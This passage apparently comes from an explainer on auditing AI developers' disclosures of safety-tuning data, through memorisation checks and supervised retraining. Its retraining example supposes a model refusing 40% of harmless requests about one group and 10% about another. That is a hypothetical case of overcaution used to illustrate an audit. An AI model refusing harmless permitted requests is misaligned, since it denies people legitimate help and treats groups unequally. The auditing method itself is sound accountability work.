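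Methods that are too weak to replace disclosure can still help an auditor decide what to ask the developer. If an open model reproduces several distinctive examples from a safety dataset that the developer didn't list, the auditor has good reason to ask about that dataset. A match doesn't prove that the developer hid anything, because the examples may have entered the general training text from a web page. Finding no match proves even less, because models reproduce only some of their training data.

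Retraining is the most demanding check. The developer can take the model from before safety tuning and repeat the tuning with only the disclosed data while the auditor watches. If the audited model refused 40% of harmless requests about group A and 10% of those about group B, several retrained versions should show a similar gap. If they refuse 12% and 10%, the disclosure probably omits something that caused most of the gap, such as another dataset, a later stage of training or a filter.
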